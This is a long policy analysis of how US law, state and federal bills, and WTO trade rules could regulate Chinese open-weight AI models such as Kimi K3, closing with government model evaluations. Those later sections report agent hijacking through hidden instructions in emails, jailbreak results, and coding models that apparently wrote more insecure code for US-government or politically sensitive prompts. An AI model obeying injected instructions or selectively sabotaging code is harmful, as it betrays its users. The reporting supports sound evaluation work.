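The government has much more freedom when it is the customer. Defense and other agencies already ban Chinese models from government systems, according to MacCarthy, and some state attorneys general have urged Congress to extend the ban to all government devices, as it did with TikTok. The CHINA FIREWALL Act, a bill introduced on 1 October 2026, would bar Chinese open-weight models from federal devices and stop agencies from buying software that relies on them.

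Procurement rules can cover both hosted services and downloaded weights, because an agency can require each supplier to declare what it uses. They can also restrict what suppliers use in their other work. The 2018 law against the Chinese equipment makers Huawei and ZTE forbids agencies to contract with companies that use the equipment, even in parts of the business unrelated to the contract. If Congress wrote the same clause for AI, a defence contractor could not run K3 anywhere in its business, but a company that sells nothing to the government still could.

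Suppliers would find such a clause harder to follow for AI than for telephone equipment, because they would have to know which models their own suppliers had used. The coding tools Cursor and Windsurf, for example, have both used models from Z.ai, and code that a startup writes with such a tool may later reach a defence contractor.

Agencies' discretion in this area has limits. In February 2026 the Defense Department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and Trump ordered agencies to stop using its products. A district court blocked parts of those measures a month later. A foreign developer would have fewer rights to assert, although its American resellers could still sue.

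Federal purchasing rules could also make a voluntary safety standard binding. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) can publish guidelines but cannot make them compulsory. NIST is part of the Commerce Department and contains the government's AI testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its guidance on protecting sensitive government information began as voluntary guidelines and is now a condition of defence contracts. Just Security expects that cloud providers and large customers would adopt model-testing standards first and federal buyers would follow. Unlike a ban on Chinese software, a purchasing rule based on test results could cover American models without a new act of Congress, though it would bind only companies that want government business.

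### The free-speech objection

A foreign company operating abroad has no rights under the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech, but its American users do. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that required the Post Office to hold communist propaganda from abroad until the addressee asked for it in writing. An American who wants to run K3 could cite that decision to claim a right to receive foreign material, and an American company that publishes or hosts the model's weights could raise its own First Amendment claim.

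It is uncertain whether model weights are speech. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. A year later, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, another appeals court agreed that code is speech but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did. *Corley* fits weights better than *Junger* does, because people do not read weights the way they read source code. Under *Corley*, the government could regulate what a model does without having to justify the rule as it would justify censorship. But a language model mainly produces text, and banning the model also cuts users off from that text.

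The most recent relevant ruling is *TikTok v. Garland*, in which the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the 2024 law in January 2025. The justices assumed without deciding that the law burdened speech, then applied intermediate scrutiny, which requires a law to serve an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and to burden no more speech than necessary. They accepted that preventing China from collecting data on some 170 million American users was such an interest. They did not rely on the government's other argument, that China might secretly manipulate what those users saw, and they stressed that the ruling was narrow.

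That reasoning applies well to a chatbot whose servers are in China, but hardly to K3 running in an American data centre. A ban on the weights would need a different justification, such as hidden backdoors or help with cyberattacks, and the government would have to show that a narrower measure would not be enough. It would also be asking courts to accept that a capability is intolerable in a Chinese model when an American company is allowed to sell the same capability.

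A safety test that covers every capable model avoids that last difficulty. It targets what a model can do, as the order in *Corley* targeted what code could do, and a model from any country can pass. The first of its two weak points is that mandatory approval before publication can amount to a prior restraint, which courts treat with great suspicion. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court allowed film licensing only if the censor decided quickly and a court could promptly review the decision. A testing law would be on safer legal ground with a short deadline, clear pass marks and court review.

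The test's other weak point is that it would grade models' political views. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* would score models on their resistance to attack and the presence of backdoors, but also on "ideological alignment with a foreign adversary". The cybersecurity measurements have a good chance of surviving in court, but requiring models to hold acceptable political opinions would be content regulation of the kind courts rejected in *Lamont* and later cases. It would also resemble China's filing test, with a different set of approved views. Removing that criterion would do little to weaken protection against dangerous capabilities.

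### What the administration considered and what it adopted

Four measures against Chinese models had circulated inside the Trump administration in 2025, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026), which relied on anonymous sources:

- Commerce considered putting several Chinese developers on its Entity List, which restricts exports to foreign organisations.
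- The National Security Agency (NSA) and the White House cyber office considered a public warning about Chinese developers.
- The White House considered an executive order letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches.
- Commerce drafted supply-chain rules aimed at Chinese open-source models.

Officials who wanted to keep regulation light stopped all four. By July 2026 some of those officials had left, including Sriram Krishnan, and the release of K3 revived the effort. The hosting order would have come closest to an admission standard because it set a condition that a model could in principle meet. But it covered only Chinese models, and a cautious cloud company would probably refuse to give an open-ended guarantee of security for any model.

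Several of Axios' sources doubted that the administration needed a formal ban. One described a "slower and more durable" process of purchasing rules, threats to use the Entity List and public pressure on American companies. Dean Ball, a strategist at OpenAI, had predicted something similar, and The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models* quotes him: "You just create enough regulatory risk that every regulated enterprise backs off." He thought the pressure should not scare the largest cloud companies away from Chinese models, because startups would then turn to less reputable hosts. Informal pressure also gives opponents no rule to challenge in court. For safety, it has the disadvantage that developers cannot escape it by making their models safer.

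After K3's release, 179 AI companies signed a letter asking officials not to restrict open-weight models, and OpenAI, Google, Amazon and SpaceX joined later. Anthropic did not sign. It opposed a blanket ban on open weights but wanted safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, and measures against Chinese developers that distil American models.

Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported that the voluntary framework the White House completed in August covers closed models that companies submit before release. The article also reported that the framework's text bars interpreting it as a restriction on open models already released. An industry adviser told Axios that officials were still negotiating restrictions on Chinese models separately. No public sign of a restriction on private companies' use of those models had appeared by early December.

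Commerce did adopt a binding rule in November, but it covered exports. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), from 19 November the rule required licences for advanced chips going to data centres anywhere in the world that rent out more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China. It also formally repealed the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which Commerce had long since stopped enforcing. The Diffusion Rule had applied American export law to certain closed model weights trained anywhere on American chips.

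On 12 June Commerce sent Anthropic an unpublished letter requiring export licences before any foreign person could use its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Access to Fable returned on 1 July with additional safeguards. For almost three weeks the government had cut off most foreign customers from a domestic developer's best product, yet it had imposed no comparable measure on Chinese models in the American market. Supporters of the race argument can fairly cite this as restraint applied to only one side. However, this was a discretionary export order, and a published test that applied to both sides would not have had the same one-sided effect.

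### State laws as a domestic standard

Some states have binding rules for frontier models. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a frontier developer's proposal to turn these two laws and Illinois's SB 315 into federal law and then override state law.

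California's definitions contain no exception for foreign companies. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, and the heavier duties apply when the developer and its affiliates have annual revenue above $500 million. Such a developer must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and must report serious incidents. New York's amended law is much the same. The version of RAISE that New York's legislature first passed in 2025 also covered a model distilled from a frontier model, if the computing for it cost more than $5 million. Such a clause could reach companies that distill frontier models with too little compute to meet the threshold.

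In practice, the state laws do little about imports. DeepSeek's V3 used about a thirtieth of the compute that California's threshold requires. A company above the threshold has to disclose and manage its risks, but it does not have to pass a state test before release. A state court also can't hear a case unless the company has a connection to the state. Selling API access to customers in Los Angeles would probably be enough, but posting free weights on a website that anyone can visit might not be. That limit comes from the federal Constitution, so it also applies in Illinois, whatever thresholds SB 315 sets.

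### Proposals for one federal test

The main attempt at a national standard began in June 2026 with the draft Great American AI Act, by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. The draft would require developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish safety reports before releasing a new frontier model, and independent bodies licensed by CAISI would audit them, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. On 23 July the sponsors introduced the part on frontier models separately as the FRONTIER Act.

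The definitions in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) have no nationality test. A frontier developer is any entity "operating in interstate or foreign commerce" that has trained a model above the compute threshold. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan gives that threshold as 10^26 operations. To "deploy" a model includes making it available for others to copy or modify, so publishing weights counts as deployment. The bill excludes risks from information already publicly available elsewhere in similar form, which should help it against a free-speech challenge.

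Neutral definitions can still result in unequal coverage, because only developers that meet the thresholds have duties. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes the thresholds in a rival bill, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order that a dangerous system be slowed or stopped.

| Law or bill | Training threshold | Revenue | Spending on AI development |
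|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, heavier duties | over 10^26 operations | over $500 million a year | none |
| FRONTIER Act, large developer | over 10^26 operations | over $50 million in three years | at least $1 billion in three years |
| FRONTIER Act, very large developer | over 10^26 operations | over $5 billion in three years | at least $10 billion in three years |
| AI Kill Switch Act | over $100 million of computing | at least $500 million a year from the system | none |

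Each of these conditions tends to favour a Chinese startup with few chips and little revenue. By the formula in the previous section, a model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token would have to train on about 170 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 operations, more than ten times what DeepSeek used for V3. The FRONTIER Act also counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which brings models somewhat closer to the threshold. The bill can cover Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance more easily because it adds up the revenue and spending of a whole corporate group.

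The FRONTIER Act also has no easy way to correct a threshold that turns out to be too high, because the official in charge may raise the compute, revenue and spending limits by regulation but has no power to lower them. The EU AI Office can designate a model for its capabilities. Without a similar power, an American law could treat all countries alike and still leave out K3's successors. That would confirm the race argument's premise that foreign models are not covered by the rules.

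The FRONTIER Act would not impose a pass-or-fail test, even on the developers it covers. Large developers would have to publish a risk plan and hire an outside auditor each year to check that they follow it. Government-licensed reviewers would assess only the very large developers. Developers would still decide whether to release a model. The main exception is an emergency power that would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk" (Crowell & Moring, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

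The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November, comes closer to requiring government approval for release. Developers would give the NSA access to a covered model before release, along with information about its training. The agency would have 30 days, with one possible 30-day extension, to look for dangerous cyber, chemical, biological or radiological capabilities. Release would generally depend on following the agency's recommendations, but the developer could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. The time limit is the sort of safeguard *Freedman* calls for. The NSA is less suited to examining imported models, because a Chinese company is unlikely to give its training details to an American spy agency, and Beijing might forbid it to. A civilian body would be a more realistic examiner for both countries' models.

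Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a self-regulatory body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry organisation that regulates American stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. Brokers generally must join FINRA before dealing with the public. The AI equivalent would require every developer, American or Chinese, to put its models through the body's tests before selling them in the United States. An industry body could hire specialists and update its tests faster than a government agency. But if the leading American developers funded it and supplied its experts, they would be grading their cheaper rivals, and Sacks already accuses the leading developers of wanting the government to eliminate their open-source competition. Government supervision would have to be strong enough for people to trust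 a failing grade.

None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won majorities in both chambers in the November midterms, starting in January, and that Trahan was reworking the FRONTIER Act, possibly without Obernolte. Her outline of 19 November would set a national minimum and let states keep stricter laws, whereas the original bill would have overridden many of them. Trump would have to sign the new bill or Congress would have to override his veto, and his June order had ruled out the mandatory clearance that an admission standard requires.

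## What trade agreements allow

World Trade Organization (WTO) rules allow a country to apply its own safety tests to imported AI models. The rules make it hard to justify testing only foreign models, and even harder to justify banning a model because of its country of origin. The WTO has 166 members, including the United States, China and the EU. Governments negotiated its main agreements before 1995, when software usually crossed borders on disks, so lawyers first have to work out which agreement applies to a model.

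### Good, service or neither

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) covers goods, and the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade (TBT Agreement) adds detailed rules on product standards. The General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS) covers services. The same AI model can fall under different agreements depending on how it reaches the user.

| How the model reaches the user | Likely category | Agreements that apply |
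|---|---|---|
| Through an API or a chatbot on the developer's servers | Service | GATS |
| As downloaded weights | Disputed | GATS, or GATT and the TBT Agreement |
| Inside a device such as a car or phone | Part of a good | GATT and the TBT Agreement |

Moonshot's API is the easiest case because it is a service delivered electronically. The WTO secretariat's *Trading with Intelligence* (2025) says that the WTO's services council noted a general view in 1999 that GATS covers such services, and that later rulings have followed it.

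Downloads are harder to classify. A customs officer would treat a hard drive holding K3's weights as a good, but WTO members have argued since 1998 about whether software delivered over the internet is also a good. *Generative AI in Cross-Border Trade*, an article in the Journal of World Trade, argues that a general "goods" label for generative AI is legally untenable and analyses it as a service. Free weights might be neither a good nor a service. If nobody sells a product or supplies a service, only a licence to use intellectual property remains, and the WTO's intellectual property agreement protects owners against copying but does not entitle them to sell in a foreign market.

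An AI model built into a car is imported with the car, so the TBT Agreement can apply to both. IISD's *International Trade and Artificial Intelligence* points out that customs officers charge duty on the price of the whole product, so the software inside it faces a tariff that services normally do not.

The choice of agreement matters because GATS has far fewer rules on standards, and its strongest obligations apply only to the sectors each member has listed. The WTO secretariat counted 141 such lists, of which 84 include some computer services and 53 include the whole sector. The United States listed computer services without limits on supply from abroad. A chatbot probably fits the "data processing" part of that sector, although the classification dates from 1991 and was not written with chatbots in mind.

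The EU notified its draft AI Act to the WTO's Committee on Technical Barriers to Trade, as members must do with draft product rules. The committee then discussed another member's concerns about the draft from March 2022 to June 2023.

### The lapsed ban on digital duties

Until March 2026, WTO members also had a commitment not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions. They made it in 1998 and usually renewed it about every two years. At a ministerial conference in Cameroon, the United States wanted to extend this moratorium to the end of 2030, but Brazil and Türkiye would accept only two years, and it expired without a deal (Jose, 2026, *A Turning Point for Digital Trade Policy*). The WTO's General Council met in early October and again decided nothing (McLoone, 2026, *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions*).

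Members never agreed on what the moratorium covered. Some developing countries thought it covered only the transmission, the "bits and bytes", which would have left them free to tax the software or film being sent, while other members thought it covered the content too. The dispute has had little practical effect so far. Ambey (2026), in *India's digital trade dilemma deepens after WTO duty moratorium lapses*, found little sign in July that countries were rushing to charge duties. To charge them, a customs service would have to decide what a download is worth, where it came from and when it entered the country. Indonesia is the only member known to have created a tariff category for software sent electronically, and it set the rate at zero.

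Two groups have promised to keep digital trade among their members duty-free. One has 23 members and started in May. The other has 67, which are bringing a wider e-commerce agreement into effect without waiting for the rest of the WTO. China has defended that arrangement, but the United States objects that it "is not a WTO agreement", according to Trade β Blog's *US, Brazil join India, Pakistan in querying WTO status of e-commerce deal* (2026).

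A duty would not improve safety, because it raises the price of safe and dangerous models equally. A government could in theory use it to offset the costs that safety rules impose on its own developers. But if it charged Chinese models more than French ones, it would conflict with the WTO's general rule against discriminating between trading partners.

### What a standard has to satisfy

The TBT Agreement applies to binding rules about the characteristics of a product. A limit on how much help a model may give with making a biological weapon fits that description fairly well. A duty on the developer to publish a risk plan fits less well because it concerns how the company behaves. Such a product rule has to meet three main requirements:

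1. Imported products must receive treatment no less favourable than "like" products from home or from any other country (Article 2.1).
2. The rule must not restrict trade more than necessary to achieve a legitimate aim, taking account of the risks if the aim is not achieved (Article 2.2). Health, safety and national security all count as legitimate.
3. Where a relevant international standard exists, the government must base its rule on it, unless the standard would be ineffective or inappropriate (Article 2.4).

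*US–Clove Cigarettes* shows how the first two work. In 2009 Congress banned cigarettes with flavours such as clove, fruit and candy, which attract young smokers, but left menthol on sale. Most of the clove cigarettes came from Indonesia, while American companies made nearly all the menthol ones. Indonesia complained, and in 2012 the WTO's Appellate Body, which hears appeals from dispute panels, ruled against the United States.

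The Appellate Body first decided that clove and menthol cigarettes were like products, mainly because of how they compete. It then examined whether the harm to Indonesian exports came only from a legitimate regulatory distinction. The United States argued that a menthol ban would leave millions of addicted smokers in need of treatment and create a black market. The Appellate Body was not convinced, because menthol masks the harshness of tobacco just as clove does, and menthol smokers could still have bought ordinary cigarettes.

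Indonesia lost its other main argument, that the ban restricted trade more than necessary. The United States could therefore ban a flavour that attracted children, but not while exempting the flavour that its own companies sold. For AI, the equivalent mistake would be to fail a Chinese model for a capability while exempting an American model with the same capability.

The United States also lost on timing, because it enforced the ban three months after enacting it. Governments must normally wait at least six months so that foreign producers can adapt. The best Chinese models trail the American ones by about six months, so a capability could spread from the leader to its followers before a test for it took effect. The TBT Agreement allows governments to act faster when urgent problems of safety or national security arise.

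For hosted models, the closest precedent is *US–Gambling*. Antigua and Barbuda, a Caribbean state with many online casinos, complained in 2003 that US federal laws shut out its companies. The United States had listed "other recreational services" in its GATS commitments, apparently without meaning to include gambling. The Appellate Body ruled in 2005 that the entry did cover gambling, and that banning remote gambling amounted to a quota of zero, which GATS forbids in a listed sector. A government that bans hosted models from abroad could face the same finding, even if it did not consider AI when it made its commitments.

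A safety test is easier to defend than a ban because a supplier can pass it. But GATS is stricter than the TBT Agreement in one respect. In *Argentina–Financial Services* (2016), the Appellate Body declined to consider a government's regulatory aims when deciding whether the government had treated a foreign service less favourably. If a neutral test put Chinese services as a group at a disadvantage, the government might have to justify the test under the GATS exceptions.

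### The exceptions

Both GATT and GATS allow measures necessary to protect public morals or human life and health, and GATS adds public order. A government using these exceptions has to prove that its measure is necessary, and it has to avoid arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination and any "disguised restriction" on trade. In *US–Gambling*, the United States showed that its ban on remote gambling was necessary by pointing to fraud, money laundering and gambling by children. It did not show that the ban was free of discrimination, because another federal statute appeared to let American companies take remote bets on horse races.

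A model's ability to help with biological weapons or attacks on hospitals clearly concerns human life, but proving that a restriction is necessary would be harder. The WTO report describes a dispute over a programme to bridge the "digital divide", in which the adjudicators accepted the aim as a matter of public morals but rejected the measures because the government had not shown that they were needed. A government defending an AI test would need evidence that the excluded models let people do more than they already can with other models and a search engine.

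The security exceptions have no such rule against discrimination. Under GATT Article XXI, a member may take action "which it considers necessary" for its essential security interests in certain situations, including war or another "emergency in international relations". GATS has nearly the same wording. The United States has long maintained that this wording lets each country judge for itself.

A panel rejected that view in *Russia–Traffic in Transit* (2019). Ukraine had complained that Russia was blocking its goods on their way to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. The panel held that it could decide whether an emergency existed, and described an emergency as armed conflict, latent armed conflict, heightened tension or crisis, or general instability around a state. A government may define its own security interests, but it must do so in good faith, and the measure must have a plausible connection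 to them. The further the situation is from war, the more precisely the government has to explain those interests. Russia won because its conflict with Ukraine plainly qualified as an emergency.

Panels applied similar reasoning against the United States in December 2022. In complaints from China, Norway, Switzerland and Türkiye, they found that a worldwide glut of steel was not an emergency justifying American tariffs. Another panel ruled against an American requirement to label goods from Hong Kong as made in China. It accepted that the United States had serious concerns about political freedom in Hong Kong, but did not think relations had broken down far enough to count as an emergency, partly because trade and other cooperation continued.

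### Disputes without a final appeal

None of those rulings against the United States took legal effect. A panel's report binds the parties only after WTO members adopt it, and if a party appeals, members cannot adopt it until the Appellate Body decides. The United States blocked new appointments to that body for years, leaving it with too few members to hear a case since December 2019. In January 2023 the United States appealed all the December 2022 rulings, and the appeals remain undecided.

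The WTO still sets up panels to hear disputes. In September 2026 it agreed to one on Russia's complaint about the EU's carbon border charge, according to TPM Consultants' *October 2026* (2026). But a country that loses can avoid a binding result by appealing, unless it has agreed to another procedure. The EU and China have both joined an arrangement under which arbitrators hear appeals, so China could obtain a final ruling on the EU's AI Act. The United States has not joined, and could block a final ruling on an American ban by appealing.

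Even a final ruling has limited force. The WTO cannot repeal a law, and American courts do not strike down federal statutes for breaking WTO rules. The winning country may eventually suspend some of its own obligations to the loser. In the gambling case, an arbitrator let Antigua do so for up to $21 million a year, which was too little to make the United States change its laws.

Smaller countries have more to fear from American pressure than from a WTO panel. Jose cites an analysis of recent tariff deals between the United States and nine trading partners. It found that Washington had used the threat of higher tariffs to seek digital commitments, including equal treatment for American digital products. For a country that wants to test both Claude and K3, its deal with Washington might matter more than GATS.

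### Source code

Some digital trade agreements restrict what an examiner may ask to see. The agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada (USMCA) bars each government from demanding the source code of software from the other two countries, or an algorithm expressed in that code, as a condition of importing, selling or using the software. The CPTPP, a trade pact among countries mostly around the Pacific, has a similar clause that covers only mass-market software.

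These clauses began as protection against governments that might pass a company's code to its local competitors, but they could also hinder safety testing. In early 2021, before the EU proposed its AI Act, GRACES's *EU artificial intelligence regulation at risk in WTO e-commerce deal, study says* reported a warning that a new e-commerce deal could conflict with plans to certify high-risk AI. The negotiators left source code out of the WTO text they published in July 2024. The United States had withdrawn its support for the clause in 2023 to leave Congress room to regulate technology companies.

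USMCA lets regulators demand code for a specific investigation or inspection if they protect it from disclosure. An agency investigating an incident could probably rely on that exception. It is less clear that an agency could demand code from every developer before approving a release, because that comes close to making access to the code a condition of sale, which the agreement forbids.

Trade agreement clauses that restrict demands for source code are a smaller obstacle to safety testing than they appear. An examiner can learn a lot about a model's dangerous capabilities without source code, by sending it requests and judging the answers. More thorough tests may need the model's weights, but these are numbers produced by training and probably do not count as source code. No such clause binds the United States towards China, so an American agency could ask Moonshot for code without breaking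 a trade agreement. Moonshot has already published K3's weights, which gives examiners more access than most American developers provide.

### Three rules compared

Suppose the United States required every sufficiently capable model to pass the same published test of its ability to help with biological weapons and cyberattacks. Chinese and American models would count as like products, since companies such as DoorDash already move work from one to the other. The requirement would not break the TBT Agreement just because more Chinese models failed, as long as American models with the same results were also kept off the market.

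Open weights would cause the most trouble. If the test gave credit for safeguards, such as refusing dangerous requests, open-weight models would do worse because anyone who downloads them can remove the safeguards. This would weigh heavily on China's mostly open-weight developers. The United States could argue that the lower scores reflect a real difference in risk if it treated American open-weight models the same way. China might answer that cloud companies could filter requests to K3, which would restrict trade less than excluding it. Filtering is a reasonable alternative for hosted copies, but it doesn't cover copies that people run on their own machines, so the government might have to set different conditions for the two.

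International standards would make little difference for now. The main one for AI, ISO/IEC 42001, covers how organisations manage their AI work and sets no pass mark for dangerous capabilities. If governments agreed on such a pass mark, a national rule that followed it would be presumed not to be an unnecessary obstacle to trade. With careful drafting, this first rule would probably survive a trade challenge.

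A test required only of foreign models would fail at the first step, because it would distinguish between models by origin when its stated purpose is to check what they can do. The United States could hardly argue that the test was necessary to protect life while it let untested American models with the same abilities stay on sale. A Canadian developer such as Cohere could also ask Ottawa to invoke USMCA, which bars discrimination against digital products from the other two member countries. Existing American powers would limit the test to "foreign adversaries". That would avoid the dispute with Canada but add discrimination between trading partners, and the test would also have to rest on the security exception.

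A ban on all Chinese models would depend entirely on that exception. The United States could argue that Chinese cyber operations against its infrastructure amount to heightened tension or crisis. China could reply, using the reasoning in the Hong Kong case, that the two countries still trade heavily. Even if a panel accepted that there was an emergency, the security rationale for the ban would be more plausible for Moonshot's API than for downloaded weights, as it would be in an American court. A ban limited to government systems is much safer, because the WTO's ordinary rules exempt government purchasing and China has not joined the separate agreement that opens such purchasing to foreign suppliers.

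China might not bring a WTO case over a wider ban. In 2020 it complained to other WTO members about American measures against TikTok and WeChat, but brought no case. It is more likely to retaliate outside the WTO, and would have to target other goods or services because American AI developers do not officially serve Chinese users.

### Safety as disguised protection

Xiao Qian, vice-dean of an AI governance institute at Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues that the US government has turned AI safety into a tool of competition. In *US-China AI race must strike a balance between security and openness*, she writes that it has made companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google "gatekeepers" of advanced AI. She worries that security arguments are becoming "tools of exclusion" that also leave developing countries dependent on a few firms.

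She mainly criticizes controls on access to American technology and the campaign against distillation, but the worry applies equally to an admission standard. The tests Anthropic supports could serve the public and also help the company sell more subscriptions, so examining its motives won't settle whether the tests are protectionist.

The design of the test is better evidence of a government's motives. A government that cares about danger can publish the pass mark before anyone knows which models will meet it. It can use an examiner that no developer controls, tell developers why their models failed and let them try again, and accept results from qualified foreign laboratories. It also has to be willing to keep an American model that fails off the market. Some of the test questions must stay secret, or developers could train their models to pass, so the right to appeal to an independent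 expert matters more here than it does for cigarettes.

Showing foreign governments the draft would help too. By the WTO secretariat's count, members have notified about 56,000 product rules since 1995 and raised around 830 formal concerns about them, but only 11 disputes have reached a ruling. GATS has no equivalent procedure for standards on services, so a government planning to test hosted models would have to share its draft on its own initiative.

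The American bills on frontier models are unlikely to count as disguised protection because their thresholds mainly cover American companies. But if Congress lowered the compute threshold enough to cover K3 but exempted small American developers with equally capable models, China could make much the same argument that Indonesia made about menthol.

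## Testing a foreign model and enforcing the result

An admission standard needs a test that identifies dangerous models and a way to keep out those that fail. Governments have made more progress on testing than on enforcement. CAISI, the American government's testing body, has published several evaluations of Chinese models since September 2025, and companies have done their own studies. No government appears to have tried to remove a downloadable model from its market for failing a safety test, so the evidence on enforcement comes mostly from bans on other products.

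### CAISI's evaluations

In September 2025 CAISI published a comparison of three DeepSeek models with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. Much of the security testing concerned agent hijacking, which CAISI describes as hiding instructions in material that an AI agent will read, such as an email, so that the agent obeys the attacker instead of its user. CAISI also tested jailbreaking, which means wording a request to get past a model's refusals.

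NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that agents running on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely than those running on American frontier models to follow hidden malicious instructions. In a simulated environment, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away users' login details. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

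CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro the following spring, but only for capability and cost. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (CAISI, 2026) reported its next safety findings in July, and they were more mixed. The testers chose the most effective of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks for each situation, and none of the chosen attacks worked on GLM-5.2. CAISI then used an automated system that continually generates new attacks. GLM-5.2 resisted these for longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the American closed models, although this part of the test covered only one malicious task and one route of attack.

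GLM-5.2 also refused most of 30 plainly malicious hacking requests, even when CAISI added the best of 30 public jailbreaks. But it refused none of ten longer tasks that required turning a known flaw in the Chrome browser's V8 engine into a working attack. Its safeguards therefore seem to react more to malicious wording than to dangerous work. On sensitive biology questions, GLM-5.2 answered less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones. CAISI graded how willing and detailed the answers were, not whether they were correct.

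CAISI and the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) carried out a narrower examination of Kimi K3. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the offensive hacking tasks. K3 scored 32% on the test of building attacks against V8, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. It did not gain the ability to run arbitrary code on the target in any of the 41 tasks, while the strongest models did so in 20 tasks on average.

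The two institutes also tested K3 on a simulated corporate network, where a complete attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the leading American models reached between steps 28 and 29. K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no defenders, so a success there shows a threat to small, poorly protected organisations rather than to a well-run bank.

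These results make it difficult to choose a pass mark. The best American models are better at hacking than K3, so a limit on raw ability would exclude them first. Their developers use filters, which the testers had switched off to measure the models' abilities, and can close the accounts of customers who misuse the models. Developers cannot enforce these safeguards on copies of a model that others run from open weights, so a suitable test for an open-weight model would measure how much harm it could do with its refusals removed. CAISI did not test any model in that condition, and it describes its GLM-5.2 safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

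### Criticism of the evaluations

Howard Lutnick, who oversaw CAISI as commerce secretary, presented the DeepSeek report as proof that "American AI dominates". The report came out of a presidential plan to promote American AI. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggested that the later evaluation of V4 Pro may have had a political agenda.

The harshest critic is Eric Hartford, who makes models with their refusals removed and so has his own stake in open weights. In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, he complains that CAISI mixed up the risks of DeepSeek's app with those of its downloadable weights, and used private tests that outsiders cannot check. He also says that CAISI left out other open models. CAISI did include gpt-oss, which is open-weight, but one such model is too few for comparing open models with each other. His point about private tests is fair, but developers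 can train a model on test questions that are made public. CAISI itself warned that its measurements "are known to have methodological limitations", as MeriTalk reported.

In the GLM-5.2 report's safeguard tests, the American models ran with their developers' filters on, while the Chinese models ran without any, as they would on a customer's own server. This comparison is sensible for a company deciding which model to install, but it doesn't show how GLM-5.2 would do on an American cloud service that added its own filters.

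CAISI has since answered some of the criticism. It committed to a set of benchmarks for V4 Pro before seeing the results, so it could not pick them afterward to favor American models. Working with the British on K3 also made the findings harder to dismiss as American salesmanship.

Chinese developers publish little that could confirm or contradict these evaluations. The research firm SemiAnalysis looked at 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies had released since 2021. It found published safety results for only 31, nine of which had them by launch, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. SemiAnalysis did not count American releases in the same way, and the Chinese companies may have run tests without publishing the results.

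### Insecure code and political content

Booz Allen Hamilton, a large US government contractor, ran more than 2,800 trials in May 2026 on four Chinese coding models and Claude Opus 4.6. It told the models they were working for different users and counted the security flaws in their code. Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder produced about 130% more flaws when the user appeared to be an American government agency than when the prompt was neutral. Two other Chinese models, MiniMax M2.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, also got worse, while Claude's code became more secure. But Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* (2026) reports that the fourth Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, wrote the safest code of the five.

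The cybersecurity firm CrowdStrike found a similar pattern in DeepSeek's R1. The likelihood of severe flaws in R1's code rose by as much as half when a prompt touched on subjects that are politically sensitive in China, according to Just Security. This could be sabotage or an unintended side effect of censorship training, which would look the same from outside. Booz Allen found no proof of deliberate insertion and called its results a snapshot from one experiment. A rule based on nationality would have excluded Kimi K2.5, the model with the fewest flaws, so its score is a reason to test each model separately.

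Political content varies considerably by model and language. CAISI found in 2025 that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many false or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models did. In CAISI's test of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, answers agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese but only 7% in English. The English figure seems to conflict with Just Security's claim that this alignment deepens with every new Chinese model.

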